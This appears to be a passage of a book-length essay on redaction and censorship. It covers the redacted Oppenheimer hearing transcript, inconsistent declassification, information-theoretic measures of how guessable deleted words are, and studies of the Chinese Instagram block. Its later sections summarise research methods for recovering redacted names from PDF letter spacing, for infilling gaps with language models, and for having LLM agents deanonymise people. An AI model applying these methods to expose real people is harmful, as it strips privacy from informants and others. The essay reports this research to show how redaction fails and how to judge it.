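In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. He appealed, and in April and May 1954 a board heard forty witnesses testify in private about his character and loyalty. The most damaging point was that he had lied to security officers about a wartime attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviet Union. Another was that he had opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb in 1949. The commission revoked his clearance, and the Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in 2022.

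The Atomic Energy Commission had told witnesses at Oppenheimer's security hearing that their testimony would stay confidential, but in June 1954 it published nearly a thousand pages of it. According to *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* (Wellerstein, 2015), the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, thought that people who read the evidence would stop sympathising with Oppenheimer.

Officials had already redacted the transcript once, for Oppenheimer himself. He had no clearance, so he could not legally read secrets, including those he had helped to produce. Each day officials cut the secret words out of his copy with a blade, although he had usually been in the room when the witnesses spoke them. The National Archives still has a folder of the cut-out pieces.

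James Beckerley, the physicist in charge of classification at the commission, made the cuts for the published edition. Asterisks marked the deletions, so readers could see where something was missing but not how much or why. For decades nobody seemed to know where the original was. In 2009 Wellerstein, then finishing a dissertation, used a spare request at the National Archives to order a mislabelled set of files and found 17 of the 25 volumes, with the deleted words circled in the censor's pencil. He asked for the other eight, and in 2014 the government put the whole transcript online without telling him. The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* also lists the deletions separately, with page numbers for both versions.

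Much of the censored testimony concerned the hydrogen bomb. The design scientists were considering in 1949 probably would not have worked, but in the spring of 1951 the physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a very different one that did. An important part of Oppenheimer's defence was that he had opposed the programme when nobody knew how to build the bomb. Beckerley therefore had to let readers see that the 1951 design was new without revealing what had changed.

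In one passage, the physicist Hans Bethe called the work of Teller and Ulam a new "principle". Beckerley crossed the word out and wrote "idea". Wellerstein thinks Beckerley wanted to draw attention away from the nature of the secret. This is about as mild as substitution gets, because Bethe's sentence, unlike the Basel version of God's lament, stays true and still makes his point. The change withholds a small hint from weapons designers while taking almost nothing from other readers.

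The most famous of the asterisks are in the testimony of the physicist I. I. Rabi, who was exasperated that the government could treat Oppenheimer this way after all he had achieved. Rabi told the board that the country had an atomic bomb and a whole series of it, and the transcript then has three asterisks before "and what more do you want, mermaids?" The missing words are "and we have a whole series of Super bombs", meaning hydrogen bombs. The joke still works without them, but the cut removes the greater of the two achievements Rabi listed. Wellerstein suggests that the problem was the word "series", because an expert could infer from it that the new design was a general arrangement that would suit many weapons.

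Beckerley had good reason to worry about experts. British scientists compiled a secret file of extracts about the design from the published transcript. The file shows that they thought the remaining text was worth studying, but not how much they learned from it. The Soviet Union had probably worked out the essentials by the spring of 1954, before the transcript appeared. If so, the cuts protected little from its scientists.

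Some of the cuts look harmless until one does the arithmetic. Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the commission, testified that in 1949 nobody knew what a hydrogen bomb would cost. It might have used up the plutonium for anywhere from 20 to 80 atomic bombs, and Beckerley deleted those figures. They would have helped Oppenheimer, since that was a high price for a weapon that might not work. Wellerstein doubts that this was the motive and points to what a physicist could do with the numbers:

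1. The 1949 design needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Every atom of tritium that a reactor made was an atom of plutonium that it did not make.
2. A plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom, so each gram of tritium cost 80 grams of plutonium.
3. A bomb of the time contained around 6 kilograms of plutonium. Twenty bombs therefore held about 120 kilograms, and eighty held about 480.
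4. Dividing by 80 gives 1.5 to 6 kilograms of tritium.

A reader who knew the amount of either plutonium or tritium in a bomb could work out the amount of the other.

Beckerley also removed Ulam's name almost everywhere, though he missed a few places. This hardly affected the case for or against Oppenheimer, but it did obscure who invented the hydrogen bomb, a question nobody had asked the board. Like the chemists in the Smyth Report, Ulam lost credit because of a cut made for security.

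The most consequential deletions concerned Project Vista, a study of the defence of Western Europe by the California Institute of Technology for the US Army in 1951 and 1952. Oppenheimer's chapter recommended using small atomic bombs against Soviet troops and argued against relying on weapons good only for destroying cities. The Air Force, whose budget and role depended on such weapons, tried to suppress the study. Oppenheimer's lawyers cited the study to show that he was not soft on the Soviet Union. The 1954 edition kept much of this discussion, but Beckerley cut long passages on what Vista was and how seriously people had taken it.

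Other cuts in this area helped or hurt Oppenheimer more or less at random. Beckerley removed General Roscoe Wilson's recollection that Curtis LeMay, the head of the bomber force, said of bombs that "they couldn't make them too big for him". He also removed Wilson's testimony that the Air Force had plenty of targets for very large bombs, which counted against Oppenheimer. He removed John McCloy's recollection that Oppenheimer wanted to keep an open mind even about preventive war, which, if published, might have done lasting harm to Oppenheimer's reputation as a man of peace.

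A few deletions had nothing to do with secrecy, though in print they looked the same as deletions of military secrets. Groves testified that the information that leaked in the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government had executed as Soviet spies, was of minor value. He still thought they deserved to hang, and did not want people to say that "General Groves thinks they didn't do much damage after all". The remark was deleted because he had been promised confidentiality. Another deletion was an ordinary question about what Oppenheimer had told security officers about a man named Lomanitz. It was the last line of a page, and someone apparently cut it off by accident. The commission's own list of deletions does not include it.

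For sixty years historians wondered whether the censors had removed only technical details or had biased the record against Oppenheimer. Wellerstein found no sign of bias. In his view, historians learn almost nothing new from the full text, and Oppenheimer looks neither more nor less of a security risk than before. The testimony about his wartime lies, which did him the most damage, is much the same in both versions. Wellerstein disagrees with historians quoted in the *New York Times* about whether the restored passages strengthen Oppenheimer's case. He considers Beckerley, who resigned in May 1954 and became a public critic of nuclear secrecy, a careful man doing a difficult job.

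At the time, the Federation of American Scientists, which has long followed government secrecy, also judged "at first glance" in *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* that the new passages might not add much. The piece relays a correction that no list of deletions could supply. The transcript has Oppenheimer saying that you can't make "an anomalous rise" twice, but according to the author Philip Stern, he said "an omelet". The stenographer's accidental, unmarked substitution is still in the full release.

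The hearing transcript is the best counterexample to the idea that removing material always distorts a text. Beckerley understood the physics and, unlike the Basel censors, did not object to the arguments in the text he was cutting. The transcript was also extremely repetitive, running to some 690,000 words in its published version, so the point of a sentence he cut usually appeared again elsewhere.

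But asking what historians learned in 2014 is a lenient test, because by then they had sixty years of other sources, while a reader in 1954 had only asterisks in place of the deleted passages. Wellerstein thinks the passages would have made a larger difference to that earlier reader, since those on Vista would have shown that Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb partly because he wanted hundreds of smaller bombs instead. He isn't quite consistent about the size of the difference. He writes in one place that these passages would definitely have changed the impression that Oppenheimer acted on purely moral grounds, and in another that they might have changed the public's view a bit. Many people bought the transcript, which FAS describes as a best-seller for the Government Printing Office, but Wellerstein doubts that many of them read it through.

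Opened archives probably also make redaction look more harmless than it is, because documents whose missing passages still matter tend to stay closed. The Department of Energy could release the full transcript because nothing in it was still secret.

### Different reviewers, different cuts

Beckerley prepared one text for one printer, but many government papers exist in several copies held by different agencies. Anyone can ask each agency for its copy, and a different official then reviews each one. *The Problem of Redaction* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a 1970 memo on how to classify information, which the Department of Energy reviewed twice, for requests made in 2008 and 2010. One reviewer released the upper of two passages and hid the lower, and the other did the reverse, so anyone with both copies can read both passages.

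The late Chuck Hansen, who spent years collecting documents on nuclear weapons, did this systematically. He stapled together differently redacted copies of each page, sometimes five or more, and compared them. He also pieced together a nearly complete version of Bethe's 1952 history of the hydrogen bomb programme from many different copies. This unusual form of collation works without an uncut copy, as long as each passage survives in at least one copy.

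Suppose each reviewer independently has an even chance of hiding a borderline passage. Two reviewers will both hide it one time in four, and five will all hide it about one time in thirty. Real reviewers are not independent, since they work from similar guides, and they will all hide something that is plainly secret. Hansen's method therefore mostly recovers passages that at least one official thought harmless, and it reveals much more about reviewers' judgement than about dangerous secrets.

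Two people with the same guide can reach opposite results because applying it takes judgment. Wellerstein explains that a guide is mostly a list of statements, each with a classification. Some are precise technical facts and others cover an entire field. The document under review never uses the guide's wording, so the reviewer must decide whether a sentence implies a listed fact, or would imply it if a reader combined it with another sentence. The reviewer must then decide how much to cut around the fact, since even a stray preposition can reveal something, such as whether the hidden word is singular or plural.

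Agencies also have different priorities and expertise, and guides change over time, usually towards less secrecy. Richelson, Burr and Blanton (2003), in *Dubious Secrets*, add that inexperienced reviewers often do not know what the government has already released. The three edited this collection for the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group that requests secret documents and publishes what it gets.

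A CIA report on terrorism from December 1974 includes a joke item about a plot to sabotage the annual courier flight of the Government of the North Pole, whose prime minister and chief courier is S. Claus. A reviewer released the item in 1997, but another withheld it in 1999.

A memo on whether the killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide had a stranger history. The National Security Archive (2019) collected four releases of it, by four reviewers:

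| Release | Doubts about the death toll, on the first page | Final paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Shown | Shown |
| 2003 | Shown | Hidden on grounds of national security |
| 2007 | Hidden as internal advice | Shown |
| 2012 | Shown | Hidden on grounds of national security |

The last three reviews achieved nothing, because the full memo had been public since 2001. Even without that release, readers could have pieced together the whole text from the 2003 and 2007 versions.

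Sometimes reviewers seem to react to a topic rather than to what a passage reveals about it. Richelson and colleagues call such topics "classification icons". One is where the United States kept nuclear weapons abroad in past decades. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly proposed that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The State Department published his full message in 1996. According to the National Security Archive, the Defense Department released a copy in 2009 with the missiles' location blacked out, even though a note on the document recorded that the message had been public. The redaction resembles that of the censor of 1575, who struck the word *talmud* from a prayer because it was on his mind.

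The Archive has published hundreds of cases in which reviewers cut the same document differently, so such differences are not rare. These cases don't show how often reviewers differ, though, because the Archive picked them for being embarrassing and would have had no reason to include documents that two officials cut in the same way.

People who agree that redactions are inconsistent disagree about how much this matters. The journalist Michael Dobbs, writing for the Archive, complained that redactions "depend on the whim of the individual reviewer". Wellerstein replies that inconsistency is inevitable when people have to judge borderline cases, and that the only way to make reviewers uniform is to have them hide everything doubtful. He would rather have declassification that is arbitrary and fast than careful and slow. This is surely right for someone trying to read the documents, since each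 inconsistent release may show text that another withheld, but it also means that every extra review increases the risk of exposing a secret.

### Whether facts come in separate pieces

The historian of science Peter Galison (2004) makes a deeper objection in *Removing Knowledge*, arguing that the guides themselves rest on a mistaken theory of knowledge. Officials who list forbidden statements assume that they can take one fact out of a subject and leave the rest. Galison likens this to the early work of the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who hoped to build all meaningful language out of isolated statements such as "Red patch here now". The project failed, he writes, because nobody could define the facts without bringing in theory, and theory connects each fact to many others. He compares removing single facts to protect a science to trying to make a picture unreadable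 by picking off the vital pixels one at a time.

The alternative is to hide entire fields, but this hinders industry and even the defence work it is meant to protect, and it creates an unmanageable number of secret pages. Galison estimates that the United States classified about 330 million pages in 2001, roughly five times as many as Harvard's libraries acquired. At the Department of Energy alone, a 1995 study counted about 280 million secret pages, which its staff would have needed 9,000 years to review. Officials who reject this approach go back to withholding single facts, which brings back the original problem.

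The official record on electromagnetic separation, a method for enriching uranium, supports him. The government released the basic physics of electrical discharges in a vacuum in 1946, and the physics of the separation itself, without production details, in 1947. By 1952 it allowed people to publish the engineering designs and performance of single units, as long as they did not identify the units as parts of the production plant. By then, as Galison observes, the main secret left was that the units were parts of the plant, and a reader who could guess this had almost all the information.

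Removing a whole field can also reveal information. Before the United States entered the war, nuclear physicists there agreed to stop publishing on fission. In the interview that Galison and Cohen published in *Public Culture*, Galison remarks that the Germans learned a lot from the sudden absence of papers. Yet in *Removing Knowledge* he credits the same silence with a success, because German scientists spent the war struggling to slow down neutrons with heavy water when graphite would have served them far better. The two claims are compatible, since a physicist could infer from the gap that the Allies took fission seriously without learning that graphite worked.

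Wellerstein accepts Galison's argument but thinks it applies to some facts more than others. The chemistry of plutonium is connected to much other chemistry, while the number of initiators, the small neutron sources that set off the chain reaction in early bombs, is connected to much less. He reproduces the minutes of a 1947 meeting from which someone had cut out every raw number with a knife. In other cases the writers left the numbers out from the start and kept them on a separate sheet in a safe.

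But Dean's testimony shows that a single number can sometimes reveal other facts. A reader could work out a quantity of tritium directly from his figure of 20 to 80 bombs. The government also kept the price of highly enriched uranium secret until 1955, presumably because the price gave some idea of how the factories made it. The important distinction seems to be whether a reader could work the fact out from other facts, which is possible for some numbers and not others. Nobody can deduce from physics how many initiators are in a store-room, but anyone with the right equipment can measure how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases.

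Galison describes how people who classify documents distinguish "subjective" from "objective" secrets. Subjective secrets, such as the number of tanks out of action, are brief, arbitrary and soon out of date. Any competent scientist can discover objective secrets, such as the behaviour of neutrons. Removing single facts protects subjective secrets fairly well but can only delay the discovery of objective ones, and the length of the delay depends on what the reader already knows.

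The connections between facts also help explain why Beckerley could cut the Oppenheimer transcript without ruining it. Because the transcript repeated information, readers could still follow Oppenheimer's argument despite the cuts, and the British scientists could find material for their file. Developers who filter a corpus face a similar difficulty, since a language model may infer a missing fact from the documents that remain.

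Galison noted in 2004 that the government was starting to use artificial intelligence to automate classification, but he did not expect it to solve the political problem of so much secrecy. A program that applied one guide to every copy might make the same cuts each time, and then Hansen could not have filled the gaps in one copy with text from another. The program would also repeat its mistakes in every copy, and no second reviewer would happen to release what the first had withheld, as happened with the Santa Claus passage.

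## How deleted words are recovered

Chuck Hansen filled the gaps in secret documents by comparing several copies. A reader with only one copy can sometimes fill a gap too, because the remaining words limit what the missing ones could be. The more predictable the text is, the fewer words could fit the gap.

### Guessing the next letter

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, published the first good measurements of this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after each wrong guess. In a passage about a reading lamp, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly, or 69 percent. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the sentence could still continue in several ways. For example, the person missed the first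 three letters of "reading", then got the rest of the word and all of "lamp".

In another version the person kept guessing each letter until it was right. Out of 102 letters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. More context improved the guesses. On samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess was right 36 percent of the time when the person knew the two preceding letters, 60 percent with fourteen, and 80 percent with a hundred.

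Shannon converted these scores into bits. One bit is the information needed to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. If the 26 letters and the space were equally common and followed no pattern, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. Shannon calculated that a letter of ordinary literary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who has seen the previous hundred letters. He put the redundancy of English at roughly 75 percent, meaning that the rest of the text already provides about three quarters of the information a letter could carry. His samples were small, and he noted that people usually did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

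He also showed that most of a text's letters can be removed without losing any information. If every correctly guessed letter is replaced with a dash, an imaginary twin of the guesser, who would make exactly the same guesses, could restore the whole passage.

This works because the letters left on the page are the ones the guesser could not predict. But a censor usually removes a name, a number or an accusation, which is the least predictable part of the sentence. Shannon's guesser also learned the right answer after every letter, while a reader facing a black bar gets no corrections. So the 75 percent figure is not the share of a redacted document that someone could restore. The reader of a redacted page does have the advantage of seeing the text on both sides of the gap. When Shannon had someone guess a passage in both directions, the first guess was right for 70 of 101 letters going forwards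 and 66 going backwards, so the words after a gap are nearly as useful as the words before it.

Training a language model to predict the next token is close to Shannon's experiment, and the loss, −log *p*, is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The main difference is that a model gives a probability for every possible token at once instead of guessing them one at a time.

### One gap, measured in bits

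Suppose a typed British police report from the 1950s contains the sentence "The driver left in an ██████." The deleted word is one of 64 makes of car on a police list, and the reader has no reason to think any make likelier than another. Since 64 is 2 to the sixth power, the reader starts with 6 bits of uncertainty.

| Source of the leak | What the reader learns | Makes still possible | Uncertainty left |
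|---|---|---|---|
| The mark | Somebody has hidden a make of car here | All 64 | 6 bits |
| The layout | A typewriter gives every letter the same width, and the gap has room for six letters | Allard, Austin, Humber, Jaguar, Jensen, Morgan, Morris, Singer | 3 bits |
| The context | "An" comes before a vowel sound | Allard, Austin | 1 bit |
| Other copies | Another office hid the driver's name in its copy but left the make | Austin | None |

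Without the mark, the reader would not be looking for a make, but the mark does not rule any out. The layout removes 3 bits of uncertainty, the context removes 2, and the other copy removes the last bit.

Austins were far more common on British roads than Allards, so a reader without the other copy would guess Austin and usually be right. But "Allard" fits the sentence just as smoothly, and someone would have had more reason to hide an Allard because so few people drove one.

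### Letter spacing in PDF files

Deleted words are easier to recover in modern fonts than in typewritten text, because their letters differ in width. In Times New Roman an "m" is nearly three times as wide as an "i", so the width of a black bar rules out most words. Some words, such as "martian", "templar" and "mineral", are equally wide and can't be told apart this way.

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, found a finer leak in PDF files, the format in which offices release most documents. When Microsoft Word saves a page as a PDF, it shifts letters sideways to correct small differences between its own measurements of the letters and the font's. Word works along the line, and each letter's shift depends partly on the letters before it. If someone then deletes a name from the PDF, the shifts that the name caused in later letters remain. They are too small to see,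 but the file records them in units of about four thousandths of a millimetre.

Most redaction software leaves behind information about the words it hides. Of the 11 tools that Bland and colleagues examined, two drew a black box and left the text underneath it. The other nine deleted the text but kept the remaining words in place, so the gap still showed at least the approximate width of what was deleted.

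To measure the leak, the researchers simulated redactions in articles from twenty years of the *New York Times*. They put each name from a long list into the same place in a sentence, deleted it, and recorded the exact positions of the remaining letters. If two names left the letters in the same positions, this method could not distinguish them, and the best guess was the one more common in the population. A reader who knows how common each American surname is starts with 13.1 bits of uncertainty about a deleted one.

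| Font and software | Bits revealed about a surname, out of 13.1 | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no nudges | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, no nudges | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, saved from Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Calibri, for years the default font in Word, has more varied letter widths, and this variation matters more than the nudges. In Courier, all letters have the same width, so the gap reveals only how many letters are missing, which gives 2.7 bits of information.

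Much of this success comes from knowing which names are common. If all 151,671 surnames on the list were equally likely, the 59 percent in the table would drop to 11. A guesser who always picks the most common name that fits will do well with people who have common names like Smith but badly with people who have rare ones, and each wrong guess will point to somebody else.

The method did much worse on real documents. The researchers tried it on 769 redacted names in files released under the Freedom of Information Act and in reports by government inspectors general. It narrowed the possibilities to a single name in three cases, or 0.4 percent, according to a 2022 preprint by Bland and colleagues that includes some details they later left out. In the freedom-of-information files, the median redaction still had 494 possible names. In more than half of all cases, no name on the list fitted.

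The names that fit a redaction can also all be wrong. In court files where the researchers could see the hidden names, about 72 percent were in a form that their list did not cover. If the same was true of the 769 redactions, about 72 percent should have produced no match, but only about 55 percent did. The researchers concluded that for the other 17 percent or so, the software had probably returned names that matched the spacing perfectly but did not include the right one. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different collections.

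The preprint also describes two court redactions where the researchers knew the hidden name. In one, 24 names fitted the gap, and the true name was the 14th most common of them. In the other, 210 names fitted, and the true name was the 127th most common. Guessing the most common name would have been wrong both times. Two cases are weak evidence, but they illustrate why Bland and colleagues advise using the method to rule names out rather than to identify the redacted name.

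Deleted words are much easier to recover when the reader has a short list of candidates. Nine redactions in a collection of declassified national security documents hid nationalities or similar words. There were only 509 candidates to try, and for five of the nine redactions just one matched. A reader who knows that a hidden name belongs to a member of Congress, or to an employee of a small company, has a similarly short list.

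Many redactions cannot be recovered. In a sample of 100, the researchers counted 52 personal names, 26 phrases too long to test and 17 numbers. Digits in most fonts have the same width, so measuring the redaction over Gordon Dean's estimate of 20 to 80 atomic bombs would have shown only how many digits were hidden.

### Words that are still under the mark

Sometimes deleted words don't have to be inferred because they are still visible on the page. In 2019, curators at the Folger Shakespeare Library in Washington had a list of about 250 early English books, out of roughly 18,500, in which someone had obliterated an owner's name. The library's catalogue described one of these names as illegible. The Collation's *Uncancelling the cancelled* reports that when the library's blog showed a photograph of the page, two readers immediately recognised the signature of the London book collector Humphrey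 Dyson through the pen strokes. They could read it because they already knew his signature.

For harder cases, the curators photograph the page with a phone and look at one colour channel at a time. Two inks that both look nearly black can differ in a single channel, which separates the name from the strokes on top of it. A thin light pad under the leaf or an ultraviolet torch can also help. The curators found these cheap methods nearly as useful as multispectral imaging, which is slower and more expensive. They give no success rate, and a name scraped off with a knife is presumably harder to recover than one merely written over.

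Redacting with ink still fails this way. The National Security Archive notes that in 2023 Sony disclosed confidential information about its PlayStation business because someone had redacted documents with a black marker.

Some digital redactions are just black boxes drawn over text that remains in the file, where anyone can copy it and paste it elsewhere. Steadman (2013), in *Predicting the text in redacted documents is close to reality*, mentions a London council that published its contract with a property developer this way. Bland and colleagues searched about ten million American court documents and found 6,541 names under such boxes in 710 of them.

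In December 2025 the US Department of Justice released thousands of files about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. News outlets and social media users soon reported that readers could recover the redacted text by copying and pasting. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, traced several of these reports and found that they had confused two groups of documents. The department had correctly redacted the 4,085 PDFs it released on December 19. The recoverable text was in court exhibits it had published earlier, including one from a case against the bank JPMorgan Chase. Wyatt, who writes for the PDF Association, an industry body, examined a random selection of the new files in detail. He did not check the redactions in more than 10,000 further PDFs released within days.

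The copy-and-paste failure was real, but older than the headlines suggested. The Epstein release did leak in another way. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that the department had redacted its audio files inconsistently, revealing sensitive information. This was the same weakness that Hansen had exploited with his stapled copies, and it involved no hidden layer.

### Predicting the missing words

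If no copy shows the deleted words, the reader has to rely on context. In 2013 the historian Matthew Connelly of Columbia University was working with other historians, computer scientists and statisticians to build the Declassification Engine, a large archive of declassified documents with software to study what governments withhold. Connelly told *The New Yorker*, which Steadman quotes, that it "might be possible to predict content of redacted text", but that the group had not decided whether it wanted to.

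The engine compared versions of the same document to find passages that one release hid and another showed. Connelly described a more ambitious step to Poynter, a journalism institute, in which the engine would compare different documents on the same subject to guess at text that nobody has released. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the engine would not produce such guesses for the time being.

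The group's later work focused on patterns of secrecy. Connelly's History Lab holds both redacted and full versions of many documents, and *How The Declassification Engine Caught America's Most Redacted* explains that comparing them shows which people, places and subjects officials are most likely to hide. One example is Mohammad Mosaddegh, the Iranian prime minister whom the CIA helped to overthrow. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) describes training algorithms to recognise which diplomatic cables from the 1970s had been classified. These tools predict which texts officials will treat as secret, but they do not supply the missing words.

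Language models do supply them. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested this on Wikipedia biographies, rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and computer-generated clinical notes. All three had gaps where names and other identifying details had been. For each gap:

1. A search program looked through a collection of background documents for relevant passages.
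2. A language model read those passages together with the text around the gap.
3. The model proposed words to fill it, and these became part of the context for the remaining gaps.

When a model fills the gaps one at a time, a correct guess helps it fill the next, but an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later.

At best, the model recovered about 80 percent of the hidden passages. It did better the more background it had, and the search results suggest why. For the court rulings, Charpentier and Lison counted how often the missing words appeared anywhere in the hundred most relevant documents:

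- With general background, such as legal summaries and machine-written articles about the cases, they appeared for 64.5 percent of the gaps.
- With other court rulings added, they appeared for 75.1 percent.
- With the original ruling added too, they appeared for all of them.

These percentages measure how often the answer was available, not how often the model gave it. The last condition amounts to collation by machine, since the model only has to find the uncut copy and use it. It is still a fair test of redacting a document that is already public elsewhere. For a document that exists nowhere else, the relevant results are those without the original.

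A reader can also identify a person without restoring any of the deleted words. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts and removed names, account handles and anything else that directly identified them, but left details such as institutions and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It gave no answer for 86 and named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

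The agent combined facts that are harmless one at a time. Singling out one American takes about 28 bits of information, and ordinary details quickly add up to that. Lermen and colleagues cite an older finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. As they acknowledge, a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, so the main change is in the cost.

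The researchers also tried the agent on real redactions. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the researchers chose 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them. The researchers judged nine names right and two wrong, because those two transcripts contradicted what was known about the person named. The agent refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Nobody had an official list to check against, so these numbers are uncertain.

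The forum users were an easy target, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rate would probably be lower for people who are. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar, because a careful attacker can decline to guess when the evidence is thin. That is reasonable, but it depends on the agent recognising thin evidence. In a harder test, a related method was used to match accounts belonging to the same person across film forums on Reddit. When the researchers required 99 percent of its matches to be correct, it found 2.8 percent of the pairs, compared with 45.1 percent when matching Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn.

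### Plausible and correct restorations

A restored text can be wrong even when it reads well, which makes the error easy to miss. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) used a language model called BART to fill gaps in redacted sentences. The results could be grammatical, plausible and consistent with the remaining words, but still contain the wrong word. The English Schottenstein Talmud made a similar error when it explained a censored reference to Christians as a reference to sun-worshipping pagans.

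The paper makes use of this weakness. A redaction protects the original well if a model can produce many different restorations that all fit, because a reader has no way to choose between them. If the model keeps producing the same one, the surrounding text probably reveals the original. Simulated attacks on redacted text became less effective as the model's predictions got worse, so the model's failures were a useful guide to how safe a redaction was.

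This resembles the police report, where Allard and Austin are both still possible. The sentence reads fluently with either name, so a reader who sees only one version cannot see the remaining bit of uncertainty. A restorer could show it by printing both names, as editors of old manuscripts print doubtful readings in footnotes.

Error rates also depend on whether a method may decline to answer. Lermen and colleagues' agent gave no answer for about a quarter of the forum users, which kept its wrong answers to one in ten. Charpentier and Lison's model had to fill every gap. Even at its best, it restored about one passage in five wrongly or incompletely, and nothing in the restored document marked which ones. Reporting only the share of correct guesses hides this difference, which matters a great deal if the restored word names an informant or a suspect.

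### Which leaks survive silent removal

Suppose the police had shortened their sentence to "The driver left." That would remove both the mark and the gap that showed how many letters were deleted. But a later page might still record that the garage returned the Austin to its owner, and the other office's copy would still include the make. Silent removal therefore prevents readers from learning anything from the mark, and usually from the layout. They may still be able to recover the word from context or other copies, although nothing now prompts them to try.

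Traces of a deleted word can occasionally survive in the layout even when no mark shows the deletion. Bland and colleagues warn that small shifts in character positions in a PDF may still carry information about the word after someone has changed the width of the gap. Their software would not have found such a case because it looked for visible boxes.

An office can also leave a redaction visible but remove the layout clues to what it deleted. The US National Security Agency advises people to replace sensitive text in the original Word document with something meaningless, such as a row of x's, before making the PDF. The positions of the letters in the PDF then depend on the replacement text. Bland and colleagues consider this probably the only completely secure method, but it requires changing the document before release, which some legal rules about the integrity of records may not allow.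 A reader can also still use the remaining words to narrow the possibilities. For example, "an" before the x's rules out Humber and Jaguar.

Substitution, as in "The driver left in a Morris", makes the context misleading as well. Bland and colleagues mention planting a false word under a black bar as a possible defence, so that anyone who analyses the spacing recovers the wrong name. This might protect an informant, but it could also cast suspicion on whoever has that name.

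Catalogues can preserve a trace of documents that have disappeared. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* counts 128,026 American diplomatic cables that officials meant to keep as historically significant but whose text is missing from the electronic archive. The records about them survive, so historians know the cables existed and can study which subjects have the most gaps.

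Leaving a document out of a training corpus also removes the mark and the layout. Any copies the filter missed stay in the corpus, along with related documents from which a model may infer the missing facts. Replacing single words with a "hidden" token is more like the row of x's. It conceals the word's length but leaves the surrounding sentence, which may be enough to narrow down the word.

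## Measured effects of censorship on readers and authors

Chuck Hansen stapled together five copies of a page to read what officials had hidden, and Jewish owners risked prison to wash the censor's ink off their books. Most people never go to such trouble. Economists and political scientists have measured how larger groups respond when a government or a library removes something, and the response depends a good deal on what is removed and how. Most of this research concerns whole websites or books, so it is more about bans than expurgation.

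### The blocking of Instagram

On September 29, 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing site Instagram. People in mainland China could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), software that connects to the internet through a computer abroad. The government did not punish people for using a VPN at the time, but few took the trouble to use one. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) studies who started using VPNs after the block.

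Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from there after China blocked Instagram must have used a VPN. On an average day, 6,368 people in the sample posted before the block and 3,376 posted after it, or 53 percent as many. VPN Express rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram, though this depends on rough guesses about how many users post and how many tag their location.

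A VPN also opens every other site that the government has blocked. On the day of the block, about six times as many people as usual joined Twitter from China, and they were not the sort of people who had used it before:

| Twitter users in mainland China | Already on Twitter | Joined on the day of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Chinese as their language | 39% | 80% |
| Posted from Beijing or Shanghai | about 30% | 15% |
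| First ten tweets from that day on that mentioned Hong Kong politics | 3% | 1% |

Almost 80 percent of the accounts that the newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, but by their second day the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked received about 160,000 extra views on the day it blocked Instagram, and in the following days readers turned to pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. This suggests that many of these readers were new to VPNs, since people who had owned one for years would probably have read those pages already.

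Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They distinguish it from the Streisand effect, in which people want something because somebody is hiding it. The Streisand effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who drew attention to a photograph of her house by trying to get it removed from the internet. The block did not make Instagram more popular in China, where it lost nearly half its active users. The rest wanted to keep using Instagram and came across forbidden material while regaining access.

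Some of the people who joined Twitter after the block stayed interested in politics. Among the Chinese-language users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in July 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as in an average week before it. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold that week, so a typical newcomer was roughly half as likely to take part in the discussion as someone who had joined in an average week before the block.

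The main weakness is that the sample includes only users who tag their location, perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the total, and they may not resemble the rest. The protests could also explain the rush to Twitter, but Twitter use did not jump on the first two days of protest, and it did not jump in Hong Kong at all. Access later narrowed, as the government made VPNs harder to use within months.

### Free access for students in Beijing

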